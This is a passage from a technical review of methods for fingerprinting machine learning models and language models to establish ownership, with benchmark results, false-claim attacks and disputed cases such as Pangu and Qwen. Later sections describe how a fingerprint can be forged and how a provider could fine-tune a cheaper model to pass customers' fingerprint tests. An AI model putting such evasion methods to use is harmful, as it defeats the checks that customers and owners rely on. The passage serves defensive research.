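LeaFBench also leaves out embedded fingerprints, so the table greatly understates how well an owner who plans ahead can do with black-box access. PROSE and the French watermark passed every ordinary alteration in their designers' main tests. Other embedded fingerprints are less dependable. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on 48 derived models from six families. HuRef, REEF and the paper's own white-box method, which is based on how a model refuses requests, identified the right family every time. Two embedded fingerprints, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain and Hash, produced their secret answers 52.1 and 58.3 per cent of the time. These results measure different things, however.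 Picking the closest of six families requires no threshold and can't produce a false accusation against an outsider. A model that gives half of its secret answers may still be easy to identify.

TRAP is also the only method in LeaFBench that searches for prompts tailored to the protected model, and it may not represent such methods well. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* reports that, for each of five base models, LLMPrint detected more than 81 per cent of derived models from text alone, with a false positive rate below 1.5 per cent. Detection rose above 90 per cent when the interface also returned word probabilities. In the same tests, TRAP and LLMmap sometimes had false positive rates above 50 per cent.

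Those results come from a different set of models, and a method's score can vary greatly with the models tested. ZeroPrint, a black-box method described below, had an average AUC of 0.913 in the tests by Wu, Bai and colleagues but 0.720 on LeaFBench. White-box methods can also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that methods designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also process images.

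### A simple test for image classifiers

On image classifiers, black-box tests have done much better, and a simple test can match elaborate ones. Godinot and colleagues argue this using QuRD, a framework that divides a fingerprinting method into queries, representation and detection. The queries can be random pictures, adversarial examples, pictures the protected model mislabels, or many variations of one picture. The representation can be the model's raw answers or a record of how similar those answers are to one another. Detection can use a simple distance or a trained classifier.

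Godinot and colleagues recombined the parts of four existing methods to make about 100 new ones. Many performed worse than the originals, but a small change could help. For example, *IPGuard* detected about ten percentage points more copies on one benchmark when its search started from pictures that the protected model mislabelled.

AKH, their simple test for repeated mistakes, uses those mislabelled pictures directly. Suppose the protected model has accuracy $\alpha$, the suspect has accuracy $\alpha'$, and they disagree on a share $\delta$ of all pictures. Where the protected model is right, the two can disagree only if the suspect is wrong, which happens on at most $1-\alpha'$ of pictures. The remaining disagreements must fall on the protected model's mistakes, so the share of those mistakes on which the suspect gives a different answer is at least

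$$\frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

If both models are 92 per cent accurate and disagree on 12 per cent of pictures, the suspect differs on at least half of the mistakes, since $(0.12-0.08)/0.08 = 0.5$. A random picture would reveal a difference only 12 per cent of the time, so mistakes make efficient queries. However, the formula does not determine how many of them an altered copy will repeat.

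Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with existing methods using 100 queries and a 5 per cent false positive rate. SAC, AKH's closest competitor, compares the suspect model's answers with one another and needs the model's output probabilities, while AKH needs only the labels.

| How the copy was made | AKH | SAC | *IPGuard* | ModelDiff | ZEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
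| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning for a new task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Pruning | 91% | 92% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Distillation from probabilities | 78% | 81% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
| Distillation from labels | 46% | 59% | 12% | 14% | 38% |
| Adversarial distillation from labels | 92% | 100% | 2% | 16% | 29% |

A verifier can detect a copy of an image classifier after ordinary alterations without access to the weights. But none of the copies tested came from a deliberate attack like RemovalNet. Repeated mistakes are also harder to count in a language model, because it has no fixed list of labels.

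### Estimating gradients from a language model's replies

If the weights are the best evidence, a black-box test should look for the information in a model's replies that reveals most about its weights. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that this information is the gradient, which describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Their method, ZeroPrint, estimates the gradient from replies alone.

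The argument starts with one unit of a network, $Y = f(WX+K)$, where $X$ is the input, $W$ the weight, $K$ a constant and $f$ a curved function. Suppose that $X$ varies around zero in a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the first and second derivatives of $f$ at $K$. For small inputs, the output and its gradient $D$ are approximately

$$Y \approx f(K) + c_1WX, \qquad D \approx c_1W + c_2W^2X.$$

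The weight affects only the spread of $Y$, but both the average and the spread of $D$. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown number. For $W$, it is $2/W^2$ from the output and $8/W^2 + c_1^2/(c_2^2W^4\sigma^2)$ from the gradient. The ratio is

$$\frac{I_D(W)}{I_Y(W)} = 4 + \frac{c_1^2}{2W^2c_2^2\sigma^2},$$

so the gradient carries more than four times as much information. This holds for a single unit whose gradient the verifier can observe exactly. It doesn't follow that a rough estimate from a whole language model's text keeps the same advantage.

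Text cannot change by tiny amounts, so ZeroPrint replaces a few words of a query with similar words. It uses code-completion tasks because even base models respond to them fairly consistently. A separate model turns each query and reply into a list of 768 numbers. If $\Delta x_j$ is the change in the query and $\Delta y_j$ the change in the average reply, ZeroPrint finds the matrix $J$ that minimises

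$$\sum_j \|\Delta y_j - J\Delta x_j\|^2 + \alpha\|J\|^2,$$

where the second term keeps the entries small. It averages these matrices over the original queries and measures the correlation between the two models' averages.

The standard test uses two original queries with four variants each and sends each of the ten queries 20 times, 200 in total. Each matrix has nearly 590,000 entries, but only four observed changes determine it, so it is closer to a summary of those changes than to a full estimate of the gradient.

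On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and TRAP had 0.712, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. ZeroPrint detected 36.6 per cent of copies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Its AUC rose to 0.778 with 14 variants of each original query, or 600 queries in all. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it still performs worse than white-box methods.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, get a similar AUC from 200 replies by comparing the changes directly. They introduce typing errors into four code-completion queries, scale each change in the reply to the same length, and subtract the model's average change. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the scaled changes that the same error causes in the protected and suspect models, and $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is

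$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(s_i-\bar s).$$

Subtracting the averages removes each model's general response to errors and leaves its response to each particular error. With the subtraction, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and detected 40.3 per cent of copies at 1 per cent false positives. Without it, the figures fell to 0.755 and 33.3 per cent. Han and colleagues also tested a trained classifier, which had a higher AUC of 0.806 but detected only 29.2 per cent of copies at the same false positive rate.

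These methods have closed only a small part of the gap. TRAP and HuRef differ in AUC by 0.282. ZeroPrint closes about 3 per cent of that difference with 200 queries and 23 per cent with 600, while SetPrint closes 23 per cent with 200. The detection rate at 1 per cent false positives is more relevant to an accusation, and on that measure SetPrint closes only about 8 per cent of the gap between MET and HuRef.

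### Using what a model knows and gets wrong

Language models can also repeat distinctive mistakes. *KBF*, short for "knowledge-boundary fingerprinting" (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), fingerprints a model using questions that the model answers consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, but that other models often answer differently. These questions fall between those almost every model can answer, such as the boiling point of water, and those where a model may guess differently each time, such as the boiling point of a very obscure compound.

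KBF tests whether a company reselling access to a language model is really serving customers the advertised model, which is a different problem from testing ownership. The verifier asks the official model to suggest obscure numerical facts, keeps the questions that the model answers consistently, and measures how often the model later disagrees with its own recorded answers. The reseller fails if its model disagrees with those answers significantly more often.

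Suppose the official model disagrees with itself on 4 of 200 questions. KBF allows for sampling error by taking a 99 per cent upper limit on the true disagreement rate, about 5.7 per cent. If the reseller's model answers all 200 questions, it fails the test if it has 18 or more disagreements.

Across 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model. Fang and colleagues also tested five models while varying the system prompt, sampling temperature and retrieved documents. KBF detected all 60 substitutions and accepted the genuine model all 30 times. ZeroPrint, which Fang and colleagues had adapted to a task it wasn't designed for, rejected the genuine model 23 times, and in an ownership test each of those rejections would be a missed copy.

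KBF's results do not show that it can recognise derived models through black-box access. The robustness tests cover quantisation, which KBF tolerated, but not fine-tuning, pruning or merging. A fine-tuned copy might give enough new answers to count as a different model. Lowering the required agreement would be risky because independent models share many answers. In one comparison of four models, each matched 84 to 93 per cent of its own recorded answers, while the others matched 44 to 79 per cent of those answers. KBF also missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, since a stronger model can give many of the same correct answers. An ownership test that treated such a match as evidence of copying could misidentify an independent model as a copy.

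### Scoring replies with the protected model

TOPF is a stronger argument against needing the suspect's weights. It scores the suspect's replies with the protected model and several public ones. *FLIPS* (2026) points out that methods which need the suspect's own word probabilities are unusable when an API doesn't return them. TOPF avoids this problem because the owner calculates all the probabilities on models whose weights they already have.

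Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on six protected models, using about 20 queries to each suspect model. Its AUC was between 0.822 and 1.000, higher than HuRef's for five of the six. At a 3 per cent false positive rate, however, TOPF detected more copies than HuRef for only two models. It did worst on Llama-3.1-8B, detecting 54 per cent of copies, compared with 90 per cent for HuRef.

These results are the best signs so far that an intrinsic black-box test can approach white-box performance, but the tests did not use LeaFBench's models. HuRef's AUC was only 0.903 to 0.960, so TOPF came close partly because the white-box methods did worse in these tests. Fine-tuning and merging lowered TOPF's scores more than quantisation did. Yang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks for future work.

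A threshold set on 70 per cent of the models and applied unchanged to the rest gave an accuracy of 82 to 96 per cent. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) shows why this kind of check is important. It tested whether model families could be identified from the number of tokens an API reports for each prompt. The method was perfect on the models used to develop it. On models held back until the end, it gave a verdict on only half of the pairs, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

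### The cost of each kind of test

A verifier who has the weights can compare them quickly. HuRef, the attention-spread method and REEF each took 50 seconds or less for four models on two graphics cards, while TRAP took about three hours. TRAP spends most of its time finding prompts, which an owner can reuse against many suspects.

| Method | Queries to each suspect | Reported time or price |
|---|---|---|
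| HuRef and attention spread | None | 44–50 seconds for four models |
| LLMmap | 8 | 78 seconds for four models |
| TOPF | About 20 | – |
| AKH (image classifiers) | 100 | – |
| ZeroPrint | 200 | 425 seconds for four models |
| SetPrint | 200 | – |
| KBF | 105–681 questions, ten at a time | At most $0.24 for the original 16 models |

These times depend heavily on the settings. LeaFBench reports 75 seconds for MET, but in the ZeroPrint experiments MET took longer than ZeroPrint, which took 425 seconds. KBF's price excludes the cost of making the questions, which was about $7 for six leading models. A later test of GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model, cost $0.67.

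A company that has spent millions on training can afford even 600 queries. The bigger concern is that a host might notice them, especially if they contain odd typing errors or ask for one obscure fact after another. Fang and colleagues reduce this risk by generating new questions and rewording them, and KBF still worked when they sent ordinary-looking questions one at a time. The table leaves out the main difficulty of a white-box test, which is getting the weights from the host and then checking that they belong to the model the host is actually running.

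## Whether a fingerprint can be hard to remove without implicating innocent models

An owner can catch more altered copies by accepting a weaker resemblance, but the test will then also flag more models that are not copies. Suppose altered copies match 60 of 100 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and independent models match 20, with a standard deviation of 10. If both groups follow bell curves, the curves overlap, and moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

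| Matches required | Copies missed | Independent models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 9% | 2% |
| 30 | 2% | 16% |

The owner could instead keep the threshold and accept looser matches, such as a keyword anywhere in a language model's reply, but this raises the number of matches for both copies and independent models. Suppose it raises the copies' average to 70 and the independent models' to 35. To keep false alarms at 2 per cent, the owner must then require 55 matches, and the test misses 16 per cent of copies instead of 9. If the looser rule had raised the independent average only to 22, the test would miss 3 per cent. Loosening a test therefore helps only when it adds more matches for copies than for other models. AnaFP's two limits on distance reflect the same conflict for a single query.

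### Innocent models that match by accident

Independent models can match the owner's fingerprint because their makers used similar training data. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested dataset inference, a method that checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's training examples differently from other data. On a scale from 0 to 100, the lowest-scoring copy of the owner's CIFAR-10 model scored 73 and an independent model scored 90, so any threshold low enough to catch that copy would also implicate the independent model.

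Other tests also implicate innocent models. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 144 comparisons between unrelated image classifiers for flowers or dog breeds. SAC wrongly reported copying in 39.6 per cent of them, *IPGuard* in 30.6, ZEST in 7.6 and ModelDiff in 4.0. *IPGuard* also missed half of the distilled copies, so changing its threshold could have reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

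A shared ancestor causes a different kind of mistake. Two companies may each fine-tune the same open model, as its licence allows, without copying each other. Yet the ten LLaMA-7B derivatives that Zeng and colleagues compared all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the original weights, so any two of them must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with each other. A test on the weights would correctly show that the two companies' models are related, but the owner of one would be wrong to conclude that the other was stolen. A secret mark that one company adds after fine-tuning can distinguish theft from shared ancestry, because the other company's model should not have the mark unless it was copied.

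### Fingerprints made to match someone else's model

The owner may also be dishonest. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the owner chose the secret key before looking at the suspect model. An owner who tries 1,000 keys on an innocent model has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

Registering a fingerprint with a date prevents this kind of search. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model, queries and expected answers without revealing them. A judge later checks that the commitment is older than the suspect model. But Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest owner can prepare a fingerprint before the innocent model exists.

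Their method reverses the search for conferrable examples by Lukas and colleagues. A false claimant looks for altered pictures that fool as many independent models as possible. The claimant trains a model, adds several others trained on similar data, and adjusts each picture to increase the errors of all of them at once. Future models for the same task will probably make many of the same errors. Liu and colleagues compared the resulting matching rates with three possible thresholds for the test by Lukas and colleagues:

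| Target of the false claim | Highest independent model | Halfway | Lowest genuine copy | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition, on faces | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

The targets had different architectures from the claimant's model, and the two laboratory classifiers were also trained on different pictures. In every case the false claim scored higher than the lowest-scoring genuine copy, so a threshold high enough to reject the false claim would also have rejected that copy. At the halfway threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible, false claims also succeeded against the five other schemes they tested. The Amazon result is striking because Liu and colleagues knew neither the commercial service's design nor its training data. However,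 the task had only two possible answers, so any mistake by the service counted as a match.

The claims also took little time to make. Preparing the CIFAR-10 pictures took about 14 minutes, and training each of the ten helper models took 18. At the halfway threshold, a claimant whose own model was only 75 per cent accurate could still claim a model that was 86 per cent accurate.

Tests that compare patterns of behaviour have the opposite weakness, because models that all respond in the same way look related. Shao and colleagues altered pictures to make them so easy that any competent model would label them correctly with high confidence. On dog breeds, this reduced the average ModelDiff distance between independent models and the protected model from 0.131 to 0.093, below the copies' average of 0.108. They count ZEST as equally vulnerable, which seems too strong, because its distance for independent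 models fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' average of 0.095.

### Letting a judge check the queries

A judge can run the registered queries on several models known to be innocent and reject the claim if those models also match. Liu and colleagues warn that a claimant who could query the judge's models repeatedly might learn to choose queries that those models don't match, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. For an intrinsic fingerprint, the owner can instead register only the model and let the judge generate the queries if a dispute arises. The claimant then has no queries to manipulate, but the owner has to trust the judge with the model.

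The maker of an innocent model can also protect it with adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 test, this cut the matching rate of a false claim from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent but lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. The extra computing is also a heavy burden on a maker who has done nothing wrong.

### Tying replies to questions

Chain and Hash, a method for language models, restricts the owner's choice of replies. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, start with a set $Q$ of ten questions and a list $R$ of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, selects the reply to question $q_i$:

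$$j = \text{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the texts are joined, and $j$ is the reply's position in the list. The owner then trains the model to give these replies. Without the hash, a dishonest owner could ask someone else's model ten questions and register whatever it answered. The hash makes each required reply depend on all ten questions, so changing one question changes every required reply.

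A suspect model counts as a copy if it gives at least two of the ten replies. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an innocent model gives each one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{10} - 10 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{9} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The low threshold makes the fingerprint robust. When GPT-4o paraphrased every reply, only two of the ten survived, just enough to pass. But the low threshold also makes forgery easier. Russinovich and colleagues calculate the chance of guessing all ten replies as $(1/256)^{10}$, but a claimant needs only two. Suppose a dishonest claimant picks ten questions that someone else's model already answers with phrases from the list. Each answer has a 1 in 256 chance of being the one the hash selects, so at least two match about once in 1,500 attempts. The claimant can reword one question and recalculate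 the hashes until two match, which would take a computer very little time.

Requiring eight matches would raise the expected number of attempts to about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A copy that gives each reply 90 per cent of the time would still pass in 93 per cent of tests, but the copy with paraphrased replies would fail.

Repeated questioning causes a similar problem, because it gives innocent models more chances to match. A fine-tuned copy may give a secret reply only occasionally, so Russinovich and colleagues measure how many trials a verifier needs for a 99 per cent chance of seeing two different correct replies. A trial appears to mean asking all ten questions once. Most fine-tuned copies needed only a few trials, but one needed 270 when a system prompt told it to begin every answer with "ANSWER:". If each answer from an innocent model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, about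 72 per cent of innocent models would give two different correct replies within 270 trials. The verifier therefore has to fix the number of trials in advance and use it to calculate the threshold.

Russinovich and colleagues also propose a rule for models with a shared ancestor. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the second company's version. The first two companies may both find their fingerprints in the third model. The first company can prove that its claim is the earlier one by showing that its fingerprint is also in the second company's model.

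### Fixing the target in advance

*FIT-Print* applies a similar restriction to image classifiers. The owner chooses a target pattern, such as a 16 by 16 black-and-white logo, and alters pictures until the model's responses to them spell out its 256 bits. The owner then registers the model, the pictures and the target with a date. A copy may get some bits wrong, up to a share $\tau$ of all $k$ bits. If every bit from an innocent model were an independent coin toss, the chance of a false match would be

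$$\sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor \tau k \rfloor} \binom{k}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

Shao and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.316, which allows 80 wrong bits and keeps the chance that an innocent model matches below one in a billion. A long target can therefore tolerate many wrong bits and still be very unlikely to match by chance.

One version builds on ModelDiff and another on LIME, the technique behind ZEST. Both recognised all 48 copies, including pruned and distilled models and models retrained for a new task, and no copy had more than 22.7 per cent of its bits wrong. Neither version raised a false alarm in the 144 comparisons on which older methods had often failed. These comparisons reuse models built from only four originals, so they cannot confirm a false-alarm rate anywhere near one in a billion.

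A fixed target did not noticeably reduce robustness when the verifier could see the model's full output. With labels alone, the ModelDiff version averaged 22.7 per cent wrong bits on copies and 36.9 per cent on independent models, putting both averages much closer to the threshold. Registration could also help an attacker if the target became public. Fine-tuning a copy to unlearn the known target raised its share of wrong bits from 4.7 to 14.9 per cent, still well below the threshold.

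Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest owner who included independent models in the search for pictures. This hardly improved the match on other innocent models, though they acknowledge having no formal proof of security.

The definition of the ModelDiff version does leave a gap. Each bit depends on how similar a model's outputs are for an original picture $x$ and its altered version $x'$:

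$$\text{bit} = \text{sign}\big(\cos(M(x), M(x')) - 0.924\big)$$

If $x'$ is identical to $x$, the cosine is 1 and every model gives $+1$. If $x'$ shows a completely different flower, nearly every competent model gives $-1$. A dishonest owner could combine such pairs to produce any logo from almost any flower classifier. The changes in the experiments were tiny, so a verifier could prevent this by limiting how much a picture may change.

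No institution yet supports *FIT-Print* or the dating rules. Shao and colleagues suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could keep the register.

### Imitating another model's fingerprint

A match can also be false because someone has trained one model to imitate another. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, study a provider that charges for a strong language model but serves a cheaper one fine-tuned to pass customers' fingerprint tests. They report that, after inexpensive fine-tuning, weaker models consistently passed several common black-box tests and remained useful for ordinary questions.

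One study proves, for a simplified part of a network, that a small adjustment cannot make a weak model reproduce a stronger one on every possible input. But a customer sends a limited number of questions, often of a recognisable kind, so a provider needs to imitate the stronger model only on questions like those. The provider in the study knows how the test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

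If a provider has a reason to fake a behavioural match, the match is weak evidence of which model it is serving. But in an ownership dispute, a company accused of copying has nothing to gain from making its model resemble the protected one. Its model could still match, because a model can learn to behave like another without inheriting any of its weights.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024, a student group at Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that processes images and text. Nasery and colleagues describe it as an uncredited derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and write that public scrutiny, including black-box fingerprinting, eventually led to its withdrawal. Shao and colleagues call the case plagiarism and cite it as a practical success for fingerprinting. The case shows that a fingerprint can help expose a copy, but not how often the same test would accuse an innocent developer.

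In another case from 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a leaked internal model that a company had shared privately for early access.

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted the attention-spread analysis by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The analysis compared Pangu with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found an average correlation of 0.927 (0.867 for the query weights, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs). Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had converted Qwen into a mixture of experts and trained it further, instead of training Pangu from scratch. They also accused Huawei of misrepresenting the model's origin in its technical report.

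Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remains.

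The statement about open-source components is also relevant to a notice the accusers pointed to in Huawei's code, which named Alibaba's Qwen team as the copyright holder (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice suggests that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, possibly with permission. It does not show that Huawei used Qwen's weights, since a developer can train new weights with someone else's code.

The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was higher than the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of other pairs. Their feed-forward weights also followed similar patterns, while those of two Qwen models differed substantially. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a shared training recipe might produce a score almost as high as Pangu's. The comparison also covered only twelve models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to show that such a match between independent models would be extremely rare.

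The measure can also exaggerate the evidence. It interpolates between models of different depths, which assumes that their curves change smoothly from layer to layer. If they do, neighbouring layers are not independent evidence, and two unrelated models whose curves both rise steadily would correlate almost perfectly.

These weaknesses do not show that Huawei is innocent. Shao and colleagues mention several studies suggesting that a well-known mixture-of-experts model, presumably Pangu, came from Qwen-2.5. The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but not enough to establish copying. Because Pangu's weights are public, comparing individual weights, or products of them, could give much more direct evidence than comparing their spread in each layer.

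A dispute over distillation, such as Anthropic's 2026 allegation against three rival laboratories, would need a different kind of evidence, for example a mark that passes from the teacher model to the student.
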